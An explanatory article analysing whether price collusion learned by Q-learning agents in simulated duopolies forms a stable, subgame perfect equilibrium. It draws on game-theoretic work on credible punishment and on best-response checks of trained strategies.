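# Is collusion learned by reinforcement-learning agents a stable equilibrium?

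## What is learned collusion, and what would make it stable?

Many firms now let software set their prices. Some of that software follows rules a person wrote, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the rewards that follow and comes to favour the actions that have earned the highest rewards. When researchers put two or more such programs (agents) into a simulated market as competing sellers, the agents often settle on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the equilibrium of the same game played once. The agents exchange no messages, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

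In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without communicating, using strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting it. Researchers disagree about whether learning agents do this, and much of the disagreement is about whether the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither agent could earn more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own, so neither has a reason to abandon the high prices. Otherwise, at least one agent has missed a more profitable strategy, and a better program or longer training might bring prices down.

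### The simulated market

Most of the evidence comes from one market design and its close variants. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a duopoly, a market with two sellers, whose products are similar but not identical. In each period both firms choose a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one firm, from the other, or not at all. Firm *i*'s sales follow a standard formula that economists call logit demand:

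q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / [ e^((a − p_1)/μ) + e^((a − p_2)/μ) + 1 ]

Here p_i is the firm's price and a = 2 is the quality of the product. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers; the smaller it is, the more readily they switch to the cheaper one. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so a firm's profit in the period is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

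Two prices serve as benchmarks. The one-shot Nash price, about 1.473, is what each firm would charge if they met only once. At that price, neither firm can raise its own profit given what the other charges, and each earns 0.2229. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the firms' joint profit. When both charge it, each earns 0.3375, which is 51 percent more, but either could earn more still in that period by undercutting the other. Under the demand formula, the most profitable response to a rival charging 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which earns the undercutting firm about 0.41 and leaves the rival with 0.20.

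The firms meet repeatedly, with no known end, and use a discount factor δ of 0.95, so a profit one period ahead counts for 95 percent of the same profit today. A constant profit received forever is then worth 20 times its per-period amount, which comes to 6.75 for the monopoly profit.

Calvano and colleagues restrict each agent to 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the one-shot Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). An agent can respond only to the two prices charged in the previous period. That pair of prices is the state, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

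### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all. The cell Q(s, p) holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price p in state s and pricing as well as possible from then on. After each period the agent revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

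Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [ π + δ × max Q(s′, p′) ]

The bracket contains the profit π the agent just earned plus the discounted value of the price p′ with the highest estimate in the new state s′. The learning rate α is the weight on this sum. In the main experiment α is 0.15, so the new estimate is 85 percent the old estimate and 15 percent the bracketed sum. All other cells stay the same. Before learning begins, each cell is set to the total profit its price would earn against a rival that always prices at random.

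An agent that always picked the best-looking price would never learn how well the others do. So the agent picks a price at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, which declines over time as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods. With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, the agent still prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million. It visits each cell about 20 times through random exploration alone.

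Q-learning with enough exploration has been proven to find the optimal strategy for a single learner in a fixed environment. The proof does not apply to two learners, because each one's environment includes the other, which keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore use a practical test of convergence, stopping a session once each agent's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all their sessions meet this test, typically after several hundred thousand periods or more.

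Each agent ends up with a strategy (a "policy" in machine learning) that assigns one of the 15 prices to each of the 225 states. Researchers can then freeze the strategy by switching off learning and exploration, and read from it what the agent would do in any situation, which nobody can do with a human manager. Two agents with frozen strategies produce a fixed sequence of prices that ends in a constant pair or a repeating cycle. Of the main experiment's 1,000 sessions, 64 percent ended in constant prices, 24 percent in a two-period cycle and the rest in longer cycles.

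A state is on path if it arises while both agents follow their strategies, and off path if it arises only after one of them departs. In a session that ends in constant prices, the agents eventually stay in a single state. The entries for the other 224 states matter only as responses to a departure, so any punishment the agents have learned must be in those entries.

### Measuring how high the prices are

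To put outcomes on a common scale, Calvano and colleagues use the average profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^M − π^N)

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm after convergence, π^N the one-shot Nash profit and π^M the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 when profits are competitive and 1 when they reach the full monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main experiment it averaged 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per period.

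Some later studies build the index from prices instead, which gives a different number. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and report a price-based index of 0.67. This does not indicate weaker collusion than the profit-based figure of 85 percent, because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level. Two firms both charging 1.775, the average price in that replication, would have a profit gain of a little over 0.86.

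A high Δ also needs careful interpretation. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out that the 15 allowed prices lie mostly above the one-shot Nash price, so two firms pricing entirely at random would earn 0.2799 each, about halfway from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit. Two firms that always charged the monopoly price, whatever the other had done, would have a Δ of about 1 even though their strategies included no punishment.

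### Why high prices are not enough

Most of this literature uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion. In Harrington (2019), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, firms collude when their strategies "embody a reward–punishment scheme" that rewards a firm for abiding by the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. Such a scheme produces high prices, but high prices can have other causes. If firms lobby a government into imposing a price floor, for example, prices rise without collusion. The key feature for Harrington is a causal link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. He likens collusion to a contract that no court enforces, so each firm must find it in its own interest to comply, and the penalty must be credible, meaning that the firms would do best to carry it out if one of them departed.

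His simplest example is a strategy that charges the high price as long as every firm has done so, and the competitive price forever after anyone has undercut. In the duopoly above, a firm whose rival uses this strategy earns a discounted total of 6.75 if it stays at the monopoly price of 1.925. If it undercuts to 1.66, it earns 0.41 once and 0.2229 in every later period, for a total of about 4.65, so staying is better. Against a rival that charges 1.925 no matter what happens, staying still earns 6.75, but charging 1.66 in every period earns about 8.23. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell two firms using the first strategy from two that always charge 1.925, since the prices are the same and Δ is 1 in both cases. But in the second case, each firm could earn 22 percent more by undercutting.

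The main alternative to collusion as an explanation for high prices is that the agents have failed to optimise. They may not have discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning agents restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Agents without memory cannot punish rivals for past behaviour, so punishment cannot explain those prices. *Algorithmic collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), calls such outcomes spurious collusion.

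Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, identify at least three phenomena called algorithmic collusion: reward-punishment schemes, high prices set by memoryless learners, and overpricing by firms that estimate demand as if they had no competitors. These firms overprice because they underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, go furthest in treating collusion as a failure to optimise, attributing tacit collusion among algorithms to insufficient learning.

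Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop a program that grossly failed to optimise, so it would be unlikely to concern antitrust authorities. They find high prices much more worrying when the programs setting them optimise, or nearly do. This argument assumes that firms would notice the failure, but a manager who sees profits 40 percent above the competitive level may not check whether the program could earn more.

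### Five meanings of "stable"

Studies of learned collusion use words like "stable", "converged" and "equilibrium" for conditions that are easy to run together. At least five are in play:

- Each agent's strategy has stopped changing. This is convergence.
- Neither agent could earn more with any other strategy, given the other's strategy and starting from the prices they actually charge. This is Nash equilibrium.
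- Neither agent could earn more with any other strategy from any of the 225 states, including those off path. This is subgame perfect equilibrium, and it is the condition that makes punishments credible.
- The high prices last while the agents go on experimenting and revising their tables.
- Neither firm would gain by replacing its learning algorithm with a different program.

Both equilibrium conditions rest on the idea of a best response. Write V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s) for the discounted profit of agent i when it uses strategy σ_i, its rival uses σ_j and play starts in state s. Then σ_i is a best response to σ_j from state s if

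V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s) ≥ V_i(σ_i′, σ_j; s) for every alternative strategy σ_i′.

A Nash equilibrium requires this to hold for both agents in the states on path. The comparison starts in those states, but the alternative strategy may lead to any state, so the comparison includes plans to undercut for ten periods or forever, as well as a single price cut.

Convergence guarantees none of this. Two agents could have tables that hold, in every state, 6.75 for the monopoly price and the untouched starting values for all other prices. (The monopoly price is not exactly on the grid, but the nearest grid price is close enough for the argument.) The highest of those starting values is about 6.3, so both agents always charge the monopoly price. Each period they update the cell for that price, but its value stays the same because 0.3375 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.75. Once exploration is over, they would pass the 100,000-period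 test and never change their prices. Yet either could earn 8.23 by charging 1.66. The cell for 1.66 still holds its starting value of about 6.15, which was calculated by assuming that the rival prices at random. The agent never corrects this value because it never charges 1.66.

This is an invented case, and trained agents have usually tried every price many times. But the same thing can happen to an estimate an agent formed while its rival was still experimenting heavily. Once exploration fades, strategies stop changing whether or not they are good. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, only one of the 1,024 trained pairs consisted of two exact best responses. Calvano and colleagues, however, used a different check and classified about half of their sessions as Nash equilibria.

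Convergence cannot guarantee subgame perfection either, because subgame perfection requires strategies to be best responses in off-path states as well as on the equilibrium path. The entries for off-path states are also the least likely to be correct, because agents stop visiting those states as exploration ends.

Convergence also does not mean that high prices would survive further experiments. Suppose both agents have learned a one-period version of Harrington's example: charge the monopoly price if both firms charged it last period, and the one-shot Nash price otherwise. With δ at 0.95, this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and with exploration switched off, the agents can keep charging the monopoly price indefinitely. But den Boer and colleagues note that a single random price from either agent sends both to the low price permanently. An agent that keeps revising its table may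 also drift away from a strategy that was a best response. Theorists study this by asking which strategies the learning process returns to after a small disturbance. For instance, Possnig's *Reinforcement learning and collusion* (2023) equates the long-run strategies of a class of algorithms with equilibria that are stable points of a differential equation.

The choice of algorithm is a separate question, because a firm chooses a program that must first learn to collude, and it earns whatever profit the program makes in the meantime. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at δ = 0.95 everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 percent of a firm's discounted profit, while convergence takes hundreds of thousands of periods. Two strategies can therefore be best responses to each other at the end of training even if neither firm had good reason, at the start, to choose the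 program that learned its strategy.

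## When is a threat of punishment credible?

Collusion in Harrington's sense depends on a credible punishment. But a firm that cuts its price to punish a rival usually loses profit too, and if it would do better not to punish, the rival has little reason to expect that it will.

A pricing agent with a frozen strategy carries out whatever response is in its table, profitable or not. Calling its punishment credible therefore means that an agent looking for a better strategy would have no reason to give the punishment up. Game theorists worked out the conditions for this long before anyone trained pricing agents, and they apply unchanged to trained strategies.

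### A game with two prices

The smallest version of the simulated market illustrates the theory. Den Boer and colleagues reduce the 15 prices to two, the monopoly price of 1.925 (C, for cooperate) and the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 (D, for defect). If both firms charge C, each earns R = 0.3375 per period, and if both charge D, each earns P = 0.2229. If only one charges D, it earns T = 0.3679 and its rival earns S = 0.1180. This is a prisoner's dilemma because D earns more than C in any single period whatever the rival does, yet both firms earn more at C than at D.

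An agent that remembers one period can find itself in four states, written here as (own last price, rival's last price). It needs a price for each state, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Three of them matter most:

- Grim trigger, the one-period version of Harrington's example, charges C after (C,C) and D in every other state.
- Win-stay-lose-shift charges C after (C,C) and after (D,D), and D when the two prices differed. An agent using it keeps its price after earning R or T and changes it after earning P or S.
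- Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price.

Two agents that both use any one of these, starting from (C,C), charge the monopoly price forever. Their strategies differ only off path.

### Subgame perfection and how to check it

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent could threaten to price below cost forever after an undercut. If the threat worked, the agent would never have to carry it out and so would lose nothing. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept, now called subgame perfect equilibrium, to exclude such plans. A subgame is everything that can still happen from a given point on. In his 1974 working paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten explains that the concept was meant to rule out "disequilibrium behavior" in subgames that play never reaches. He also gave the concept its present name there, because he now wanted to use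 the word "perfect" for an even stricter concept.

The one-shot deviation principle lets us check for subgame perfection without examining every one of an agent's infinitely many alternative plans. If agents discount the future and profits are bounded, two strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no agent, in any state, can gain by departing from its strategy for one period and then following it again.

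One direction is obvious, because a profitable one-shot deviation is itself a better plan. For the other direction, suppose that from some state an agent has a plan that beats its strategy by an amount g. The plan may depart from the strategy infinitely often, but profits in the distant future are worth almost nothing today, so the agent can return to its strategy after some large number of periods and still keep more than half of g. From the last period in which this shortened plan departs from the strategy, the plan is a one-shot deviation. If that deviation is not profitable, the agent can cancel it without loss, which leaves a plan with one fewer departure, and the same reasoning applies to the new last departure. If none of the departures were profitable, the agent could cancel them all and return to its original strategy without loss, which contradicts the plan's gain, so at least one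 one-shot deviation must be profitable. A course *Handout* on repeated games gives this argument for games of finite length, and discounting extends it to games without an end.

When two agents remember only the last period's prices, checking every state is enough to establish whether their threats are credible, because an agent gains nothing by remembering more if its rival responds only to those prices. In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, the check takes 6,300 comparisons (225 states × 14 alternative prices × 2 agents), which a computer can do immediately.

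The check has to include off-path states even if one cares only about Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat with an impatient δ of 0.17. Staying at C earns each agent 0.407 in total. If one agent charges D once and then returns to tit-for-tat, its payoffs alternate between T and S and total 0.400, so a single price cut is unprofitable. Charging D forever earns 0.414, more than staying at C. This plan departs from tit-for-tat twice, at (C,C) and in the next state, where tit-for-tat prescribes C. Testing only single price cuts from the collusive price would therefore fail to show that this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

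### Which of the three punishments are credible?

Under grim trigger, an agent that undercuts earns T once and P ever after. Staying at C is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

In the other three states, both agents charge D from then on, whatever either one does. An agent that charged C instead would earn S rather than P for one period and would not change later play. So the punishment is credible at every δ, and grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least 0.21.

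Under win-stay-lose-shift, the undercut earns T. Both agents then charge D for one period and earn P, after which both return to C. Only two periods differ from what the agent would have earned by staying, so it stays if T + δP ≤ R + δR, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.265.

The temptation to deviate is the same after (D,D), because both agents are again about to charge C. When last period's prices differed, both are supposed to charge D. An agent that charged C would earn S rather than P, and because the prices would differ again, both agents would have to repeat the punishment. Win-stay-lose-shift is therefore subgame perfect at discount factors of 0.265 and above.

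Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, the plans worth considering are always charging C, always charging D, and alternating between them. Always charging C beats alternating when δ is above (T − R)/(R − S) ≈ 0.139, and beats always charging D when δ is above 0.21. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium from δ = 0.21, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

When a rival undercuts an agent, tit-for-tat prescribes that the agent charge D in the next period. The rival, meanwhile, copies the agent's last price, C, and the two then take turns undercutting each other forever. If the agent charges C instead, both charge C from then on. Punishing is at least as good as forgiving only if T + δS ≥ R + δR, which requires δ to be at most 0.139. At δ = 0.95, punishing is worth 4.92 and forgiving 6.75. An agent that optimised would therefore forgive, and a rival that knew this could undercut it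 without being punished.

Tit-for-tat also requires the agent that undercut to charge C while the other charges D, but that agent earns more by staying at D unless δ is at least (P − S)/(T − P) ≈ 0.723. No δ can meet this condition and also be below 0.139. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* finds that tit-for-tat is subgame perfect at exactly one discount factor, but that result holds for payoffs in which T + S equals R + P. Here the sums are 0.486 and 0.560, so tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at any discount factor.

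| State (own, rival's last price) | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | δ ≥ 0.21 | δ ≥ 0.265 | δ ≥ 0.139 |
| (C,D): the rival undercut | any δ | any δ | δ ≤ 0.139 |
| (D,C): the agent undercut | any δ | any δ | δ ≥ 0.723 |
| (D,D) | any δ | δ ≥ 0.265 | δ ≤ 0.723 |
| Subgame perfect | δ ≥ 0.21 | δ ≥ 0.265 | never |

The entries give the discount factors at which a one-shot deviation from that state does not pay.

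Den Boer and colleagues checked all 256 pairs of one-period strategies by computer and found only three equilibria of this kind, all symmetric: grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, and always charging D, which is an equilibrium at every δ. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list the equilibria, but checking a given pair is still easy. The thresholds above assume that agents do not explore, and exploration raises them. Theory does not determine how often trained agents arrive at such strategies.

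The thresholds also depend on allowing only one undercutting price. In the full market, the best undercutting price is 1.66, which earns 0.41. To deter undercutting, δ must then be at least about 0.39 under grim trigger, or about 0.65 if the punishment is one period at the Nash price followed by a return to the monopoly price. Both are still far below the 0.95 that most simulations use.

Requiring threats to be credible restricts which strategies two patient firms can use to sustain a price, but it does not lower the highest price they can sustain. Tit-for-tat's threat is not credible, but grim trigger's is, and grim trigger supports the same price at the same minimum discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give general conditions under which Nash and subgame perfect equilibria allow the same payoffs once δ is high enough.

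### What a punishment must do

A credible punishment must meet three conditions. First, the undercutting agent must lose more from the punishment than it gained from the undercut. Second, the other agent must earn at least as much by punishing as by forgiving. Third, the undercutting agent must earn at least as much by accepting the punishment as by resisting it, since a return to high prices usually depends on what both agents do. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, tit-for-tat meets the first and third conditions but not the second.

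The oldest solution is in Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). According to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), Friedman showed that firms can sustain any outcome that both prefer to a one-shot Nash equilibrium by reverting to that equilibrium forever after any departure. This punishment passes the second and third tests because, once it begins, each firm is already doing the best it can in the current period, and what it does now doesn't affect later periods. But the punishment can be no harsher than one-shot competition, so Friedman's strategy fails if firms are too impatient for that to deter them.

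In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), Dilip Abreu found that among punishments that treat all firms alike, the most severe credible one has two phases, a stick and a carrot. All firms first set prices or quantities that leave them worse off than one-shot competition would, and then return to colluding. According to a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), the carrot is "the most attractive collusive regime which can credibly be offered". Firms go through with the first phase because skipping it would restart it and delay their return to collusion.

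Win-stay-lose-shift is a stick-and-carrot scheme with a mild punishment. If one agent undercuts, both play D for one period. If one of them departs from D during that period, they repeat it, and once both have played D, they return to C. An agent can follow this scheme with one period of memory, because the last pair of prices identifies the phase.

### Do harshness, length and aim matter?

When an agent considers undercutting, only the total loss from punishment matters, discounted to the moment it decides. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, shows this for firms that choose quantities and have a positive production cost. In one scheme, firms punish for a single day by producing so much that the price falls to zero and every firm loses its production costs. In the other, they punish for several days, producing less each day but still enough to keep the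 price at zero. When firms choose the best version of each scheme, a firm facing punishment expects a discounted total profit of exactly zero under both. It could secure that much by producing nothing, so no credible punishment can go lower. The two schemes support the same collusive output at the same discount factors.

In the two-price game, the length of the punishment matters somewhat for impatient agents but hardly at all for patient ones. One period of D deters undercutting when δ is at least 0.265, two periods when it is at least 0.218, and permanent D when it is at least 0.21. No strategy can deter undercutting at a lower δ than 0.21, because an agent that always charges D earns at least P per period whatever its rival does. At δ = 0.95, an agent gains 0.03 by undercutting, while one period of D reduces its later earnings by 0.11 and permanent D reduces them by 2.18, so either punishment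 is more than enough to deter it.

On the 15-price grid, firms can punish each other only slightly more harshly than by charging Nash prices. The lowest price is 1.43, and by the demand formula, a firm whose rival charged 1.43 forever could still earn about 0.204 per period, compared with 0.223 in one-shot competition. Abreu's most severe punishments are meant for markets where firms can hurt each other more than that, or where they care less about the future.

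A credible punishment can depend on which firm deviated without depending on how it deviated. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), Abreu describes a strategy profile by a few paths, each an infinite sequence of actions for all players. For two firms there are three: the initial path, a punishment path for firm 1 and a punishment path for firm 2. Whenever firm j alone deviates from the current path, play switches to the start of j's punishment path, even if j was already being punished. If the profile is subgame perfect, the punishment paths form a simple penal code. Abreu proves that every outcome of a pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium is also the outcome of a subgame perfect profile of this simple kind.

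Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate the condition for such a profile to be an equilibrium. With the discounting written out, it is that for each firm j, on every path and at every date,

A threat of punishment is credible if the following condition holds for every firm j at every step of every punishment path, where δ is the discount factor: (j's best one-period profit) − (j's prescribed profit) ≤ δ × [ (value to j of the rest of the path) − (value to j of its own punishment path) ].

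This condition applies the one-shot deviation principle to three paths. Its right-hand side does not depend on how far firm j cut its price, so there is no need, in Abreu's phrase, to "make the punishment fit the crime". The same punishment can deter a cut of four cents and a cut of forty, provided it outweighs the gain from the most tempting cut. Mailath, Nocke and White (2017), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, found that in some games where players move one after another within a period, sustaining an outcome may require punishments tailored to the deviation. The standard pricing simulations have simultaneous moves, so this exception does not apply to them.

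The length and severity of a learned punishment therefore don't establish whether it is credible. A brief, mild punishment may be fully credible at δ = 0.95, and a severe price war may be one that either agent would gain by abandoning. Sivachandran and Paleja's method for preventing collusion assumes that colluding Q-learning agents have in effect learned a simple penal code, which they say is a modelling assumption, not an established result.

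### Strategies with short memories

Abreu's paths can depend on the whole history of play, but the simulated agents see only a state. The matching concept is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy depends only on the state and is a best response from every state. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) limits the state to what directly affects current profits, a restriction that simulation studies tend to relax.

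In Maskin and Tirole's model, two firms sell identical products and take turns setting prices, each of which stays fixed for two periods. The rival's current price therefore affects a firm's profits, and it is the only state variable. In one of their examples, firms can charge any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1, and the monopoly price is 1/2. Each firm answers 1/2 with 1/2 and answers a cut to 1/3 with a deeper cut to 1/6. At 1/6 it randomizes between staying there and returning to 1/2, with odds that leave it indifferent. If the monopoly profit is scaled to 9 per period and shared equally, staying at 1/2 is worth 90 to each firm at a discount factor of δ = 0.95. Undercutting to 1/3 earns 8 immediately but is worth only 85.2 in total. The threat is also credible, because a firm that has been undercut gets 88 by cutting to 1/6 and only 85.5 by returning to 1/2 immediately. Maskin and Tirole observe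 that a price war has to be long enough to deter undercutting but not so costly that the other firm gives in immediately.

A firm in this model cuts its price to win back customers and does not need to know who started the price war. When firms set prices simultaneously, however, last period's prices have no effect on today's sales. Firms react to them only because other firms do, and Maskin and Tirole call the resulting equilibria "bootstrap" equilibria. Under their strict definition of Markov perfect equilibrium, the market studied by Calvano and colleagues would have no such equilibrium with collusive prices. Its agents can learn to punish because the researchers included last period's prices in the state. Den Boer and colleagues emphasize this and describe the existence of collusive equilibria as "pre-programmed" by the choice of states and prices. The criticism is partly fair, but real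 firms do watch their rivals' past prices, so a state that includes them is hardly artificial, and the existence of an equilibrium does not mean that agents will find it.

### Games with a known end

All of this assumes that no period is known to be the last. Suppose both firms know the two-price game will end after 100 periods. In period 100 there is no future to protect, so both charge D. In period 99 both know that they will earn P in the next period whatever they do now. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* presents this step by adding the final-round payoff to every cell of the payoff table. Each cell rises by the same amount, so the incentives don't change and D is again the only equilibrium. The argument repeats back to period 1, so both firms charge D in every period. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, notes that the argument cannot start without a last period.

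Simulated sessions end, but the agents receive no information about when, and the Q-learning update treats every period as if another will follow. A δ of 0.95 can also represent a 5 percent chance that the market closes after each period. The market then lasts 20 periods on average, but no period is known in advance to be the last.

Unravelling also requires the one-shot game to have a single equilibrium. If it has two, firms can agree to play the better one in the final periods as a reward for colluding, and the worse one as a punishment for deviating. On the 15-price grid, the demand formula implies that both firms charging 1.47 is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and that both charging 1.51 is also one, by a very small margin. Each firm earns 0.220 at 1.47 and 0.236 at 1.51, and firms could in principle use this difference to support some collusion even if they know when the game ends.

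### Would the firms agree to forgive?

Subgame perfection rules out punishments that either firm would abandon on its own, but Farrell and Maskin (1989) object in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that both firms might abandon a punishment together. Under grim trigger, one undercut leaves both firms earning P forever, although they could still earn R by cooperating. If they can talk, the injured firm might propose overlooking the undercut "just this once", a phrase from Farrell and Maskin's companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989). If both firms expect that conversation, the threat of punishment won't deter either from undercutting.

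They therefore propose that an equilibrium should also be weakly renegotiation-proof, which means that play can never reach a point where both firms would prefer to play as the same equilibrium prescribes at some other point. Grim trigger fails this requirement. Win-stay-lose-shift also fails it, because at δ = 0.95 play from the start of its punishment is worth 6.64 to each agent, while skipping the punishment is worth 6.75.

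Farrell at first thought that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not meet this requirement. Eric van Damme, in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), showed that it can if the punishment benefits the injured firm. The firm that undercut charges C for one period while the other charges D, and then both return to C. In the two-price game at δ = 0.95, punishing is worth 6.78 to the injured firm and forgiving is worth 6.75, so it will not agree to skip the punishment. The firm that undercut gets 6.53 by accepting the punishment and 6.43 by refusing for one period and then accepting, so it accepts. One period of punishment is enough when δ is at least (P − S)/(R − S) ≈ 0.48.

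Renegotiation-proofness shrinks the set of collusive outcomes in many markets. For identical products, Farrell and Maskin calculate that each of two patient price-setting firms must receive at least nearly a third of the monopoly profit, which an equal split satisfies. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found an error in the general proof and repaired it with slightly stronger conditions. But in Maskin and Tirole's model with alternating moves, the requirement favours collusion, because when firms are patient the only symmetric equilibrium that survives it is the one at the monopoly price.

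It is doubtful how far the objection applies to learned strategies, because it depends on the parties being able to discuss a fresh start, and the simulated agents exchange no messages. They would also find van Damme's solution hard to carry out with two prices and one period of memory. After the period of penance, an agent remembers only that the firm that submitted charged C and the firm that punished charged D. It would remember the same prices if the punisher had just undercut again, so the roles reverse in every period from then on, which makes the strategy tit-for-tat. With 15 prices, agents could reserve one price for punishing and use others for undercutting, but they would have to learn that convention too.

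## Do trained agents play best responses to each other?

Patient firms can sustain high prices with many different equilibrium strategies, but agents that learn by trial and error may end up with strategies that are not an equilibrium. If the strategies are small enough to write out as tables, a computer can check whether the two in any given pair are best responses to each other.

### How the exact check works

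The researcher freezes both strategies, picks one agent and treats its rival as part of the environment. A frozen rival is only a rule: in state s it charges σ_j(s), every time. The chosen agent i therefore faces a decision problem with a single decision-maker. If it charges p in state s, it earns π_i(p, σ_j(s)), and the next state s′ is the pair of prices (p, σ_j(s)). The most it can earn in total by charging p now and pricing as well as possible afterwards is

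Q*(s, p) = π_i(p, σ_j(s)) + δ × max Q*(s′, p′)

where the maximum is over the next price p′. The formula resembles the rule the agents learn by, but it involves no estimation, because the researcher knows both the profit function and the rival's strategy. Dynamic programming solves it. The computer fills a table with arbitrary numbers, replaces every cell with the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats. With δ at 0.95, each round shrinks the largest error by at least 5 percent, so after 250 rounds no cell is off by more than 0.0001. The standard market has 3,375 cells, and the whole calculation takes a moment.

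In each state, the best price is the one with the highest Q*. An agent plays a best response on path if its learned price is the best one in every state the pair visits. If both agents do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If both agents' learned prices are best in all 225 states, the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Two agents playing tit-for-tat in the two-price game, with δ at 0.95, show how the results can differ between states. A rival that copies the agent's last price is best met with C in every state:

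| State (own, rival's last price) | Best price | Tit-for-tat's price | Best possible total | Tit-for-tat's total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | C | C | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0% |
| (C,D) | C | D | 6.75 | 4.92 | 27% |
| (D,C) | C | C | 6.53 | 4.79 | 27% |
| (D,D) | C | D | 6.53 | 4.46 | 32% |

If the pair starts at (C,C), it passes the on-path check but fails the check over all states. In state (D,C), tit-for-tat sets the right price but still loses 27 percent because it sets wrong prices in later states.

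The last column shows what Calvano and colleagues call the Q-loss, which their online appendix defines as the percentage difference between the most an agent could earn against its rival's final strategy and what it earns with its own. For this pair, the Q-loss is zero on path and averages 21 percent over all four states.

It is not entirely clear how Calvano and colleagues computed the best response. They write that fixing the rival's strategy produces "a system of linear equations", but the equations for a best response contain a maximum, so they are not linear, although one standard method solves them through a series of linear systems. The equations are linear to begin with only if the agent's own later prices are also held at their learned values, and then the check covers only one-shot deviations. By the one-shot deviation principle, this doesn't change which pairs of strategies pass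 when every state is checked, but when only the states on the path of play are checked, a pair can pass without being a Nash equilibrium.

### Half the sessions pass on path, almost none off path

In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, 50.5 percent of the 1,000 sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium by their check. The rate was 67.2 percent in sessions with constant prices, 29.4 percent in those with a two-period cycle and 2.5 percent in those with longer cycles. Part of this drop is expected, because in a cycle both agents must play best responses in two or more states instead of one. But if the chance of passing were 67 percent in each state independently, 45 percent of two-period cycles would pass, not 29.4 percent. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agents in a two-period cycle may be alternating around a target price that is missing from the grid, while longer cycles may reflect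 real difficulty in coordinating.

The average Q-loss on path was 0.2 percent. This includes the equilibrium sessions, where the loss is zero, so the average in the remaining sessions was about 0.4 percent.

Agents that explored more were more likely to end in equilibrium. When Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration fastest, agents visited each cell at random only about four times, and equilibrium was uncommon. With about 20 random visits per cell, as in the main experiment, half the sessions reached equilibrium. Even with the worst combination of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average on-path loss was at most 1.2 percent.

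Subgame perfection was very rare, as one would expect with 225 states. Even if the chance that both agents played best responses were 95 percent in each state, independently of the others, only about one pair in 100,000 would do so in every state. Charts in the online appendix put the actual share of states in which both agents play best responses much lower, at roughly 5 to 30 percent, depending on the learning parameters. The average Q-loss over all states was 1.8 percent in the main experiment, whether or not the session ended in Nash equilibrium. Agents that had learned best responses to each other's usual prices were therefore no better than other agents at responding to unusual prices, which are the ones that trigger punishments.

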